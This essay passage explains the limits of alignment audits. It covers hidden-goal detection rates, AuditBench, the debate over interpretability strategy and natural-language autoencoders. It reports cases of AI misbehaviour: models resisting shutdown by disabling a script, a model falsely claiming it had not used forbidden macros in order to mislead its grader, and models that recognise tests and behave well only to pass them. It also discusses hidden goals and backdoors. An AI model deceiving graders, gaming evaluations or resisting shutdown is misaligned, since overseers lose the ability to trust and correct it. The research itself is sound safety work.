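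Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) raises the same problem about the company's own work with the question "Did our audit catch everything?" To measure how much an audit misses, Anthropic's researchers built AI agents that can repeat the hidden-goal investigation many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

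These rates show how little a clean result can prove. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. If the audit finds an existing goal with probability d, and the auditor checks every suspicion well enough to avoid false alarms, then

P(goal, given a clean audit) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Chance of finding an existing goal (d) | Probability of a goal after a clean audit |
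|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

With the pooled agents, a confirmed discovery raises the probability from 10% to 100%, while a clean audit lowers it only to 6.1%.

Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are independent. If they are, ten runs that each have a 13% chance of finding a hidden goal would find it 75% of the time, and ten clean runs would lower the probability of a hidden goal to 2.7%. But if half of all hidden goals left no trace that the auditor's tools could detect, no number of clean runs would lower that probability below 5.3%. Repeated runs can miss the same goals for this reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Anthropic's agents could find the goal with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

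Real detection rates could be lower than 42%. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested the agents on the same hidden-goal model, and that implanted faults may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each version and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

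| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Tools that use the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The hidden-goal model learned about its goal from documents, so it may have been an easier case than a model whose goal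 arose by accident.

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes didn't use a helpful tool, couldn't distinguish relevant evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from what they saw. The probability d in the formula therefore depends on both the investigator and how much of the model the method can explain.

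### Listing every feature

Safety researchers would like stronger guarantees, such as "a model will never lie", which cover situations nobody has tested. Machine learning usually deals with average performance on familiar kinds of data, so it offers little help with the worst case on unfamiliar data. Olah suggests that if researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they could check each one, which would in some sense cover everything the model can do. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks it would require solving superposition and making the methods work on very large models.

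A list of features is appealing for safety audits because it is finite, while the possible inputs are practically endless. Existing lists are far from complete, as the error nodes in Haiku's attribution graphs show. Even a complete list would not be enough, because a harmful plan could combine features that are harmless separately. Haiku's 30 million features can form about 450 trillion pairs, so researchers would also need general rules about which combinations can occur and what they do.

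### The pragmatic case and its critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, once hoped to understand neural networks completely, but announced in December 2025 that it had changed course. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose problems that matter for safety and judge their progress by measurable tasks, such as extracting a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

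Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared its activity on a single pair of prompts to obtain a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this vector, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the 0% result was misleading. The DeepMind team mentions, but doubts, another explanation, which is that the vector might include concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour. Even if the 8% is accurate, it only measures behaviour on those tests, and the model could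 behave worse elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's team is critical of its own earlier work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how well they reproduced a model's activity with few features. In retrospect, the team could not say what it meant when the error in that reproduction fell but remained substantial. It learned more from practical tests, some of them disappointing. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from a few features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

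In the essay's view, some legible structure accounts for the main features of a model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules also affects its performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its influence. That is reasonable for someone looking for the cause of a known problem, but an auditor who wants to rule out rare failures has to worry most about the tail. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided other methods fill the gaps. If that meant an 81% chance of finding a hidden goal, a clean audit would lower the probability in the earlier example from 10% to 2.1%, which would be a real improvement but not a guarantee.

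In another of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Confusion was an adequate explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but it would have been a poor basis for trusting other models.

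Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can confuse the programmer. A proper debugger may reveal several false assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao points to progress since the 26-head circuit for names in GPT-2, which left the neurons unexplained. Newer circuits for tasks of similar difficulty need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 has 64 channels). Those circuits come from models that researchers trained to be simple, though Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models. Gao concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest proposed measures of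 understanding.

One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question about a model, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would come close, but self-repair and negative heads made them less optimistic. This objection is strong, but it counts against any clean audit, including a pragmatic one. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that developers will be tempted to train models until the warning signs disappear. A model might then learn to hide the signs while keeping the fault, and a deeper account of the mechanism might be harder to evade.

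Other critics dislike the emphasis on measurable tasks. A commenter on the DeepMind essay doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and thought planning for usefulness steers people away from fundamental science. The team accepts that this might be true and wants some of the field to keep doing basic research. It also warns that a task can be a poor stand-in for the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives strategically. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps are partly right and proposes training AI systems to do the interpreting instead.

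### Descriptions of activity in plain English

Anthropic used a tool of that general kind in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the model's activity at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which they measure by

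share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

The finished tools reach 0.6 to 0.8. Anyone can read the result without having to label features first.

Some findings from these audits were easy to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Those examples show that the data was faulty, even if much else in the descriptions was wrong.

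In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The evidence that it had not planned to deceive is weaker, because it depends on the absence of any reference to deception in the earlier descriptions.

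Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take an example from the system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which its developer describes the model and its safety tests. The model had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The model gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions presented the line as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the work.

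The same tool can estimate how often a model internally represents that it might be in a test. The researchers used it to describe Opus 4.6's activity at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test. They flagged only two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged.

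Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these figures only to compare one test with another. A low figure is particularly hard to interpret. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. If signs of awareness appear at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Describing every token in a long transcript would require generating too much text, since each description is about 500 tokens long.

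They also repeated the hidden-goal audit with AI agents. Agents with the descriptions could identify the goal without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they did not find significantly more of the individual biases. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the goal behind them. An auditor who used only the later layer would have missed the main finding.

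### Checking the describer

A fluent description can be wrong without the reader noticing. The tools that write these descriptions often make false statements about the text the model is reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. People can check these statements against the text, but they have no such check for statements about what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They have shown this only for statements about the text. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor.

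Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a second model reconstructs a network's activity from its description because researchers cannot check the description directly. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must contain some information about the activity. But that information could be in a private code rather than in the ordinary meaning of the words. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information the second model uses is in the ordinary meaning.

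*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tests the method differently, by changing what the describer learns from before its main training. The describer normally learns from another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking. For a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced these guesses with implausible ones. The resulting tool reconstructed the activity almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the statements are true.

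Experiments on the model are a better check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6's activity as it began the second line of a rhyme, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model was planning to write "rabbit", but it doesn't test whether the description left out other plans.

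In 2023, Olah worried that people who rely on AI to audit AI would have to decide whether to trust the auditor, and that it might fail when other safety measures do. This concern is greater when the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a secret trigger, might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. An auditor could then read every description and find no mention of the trigger.
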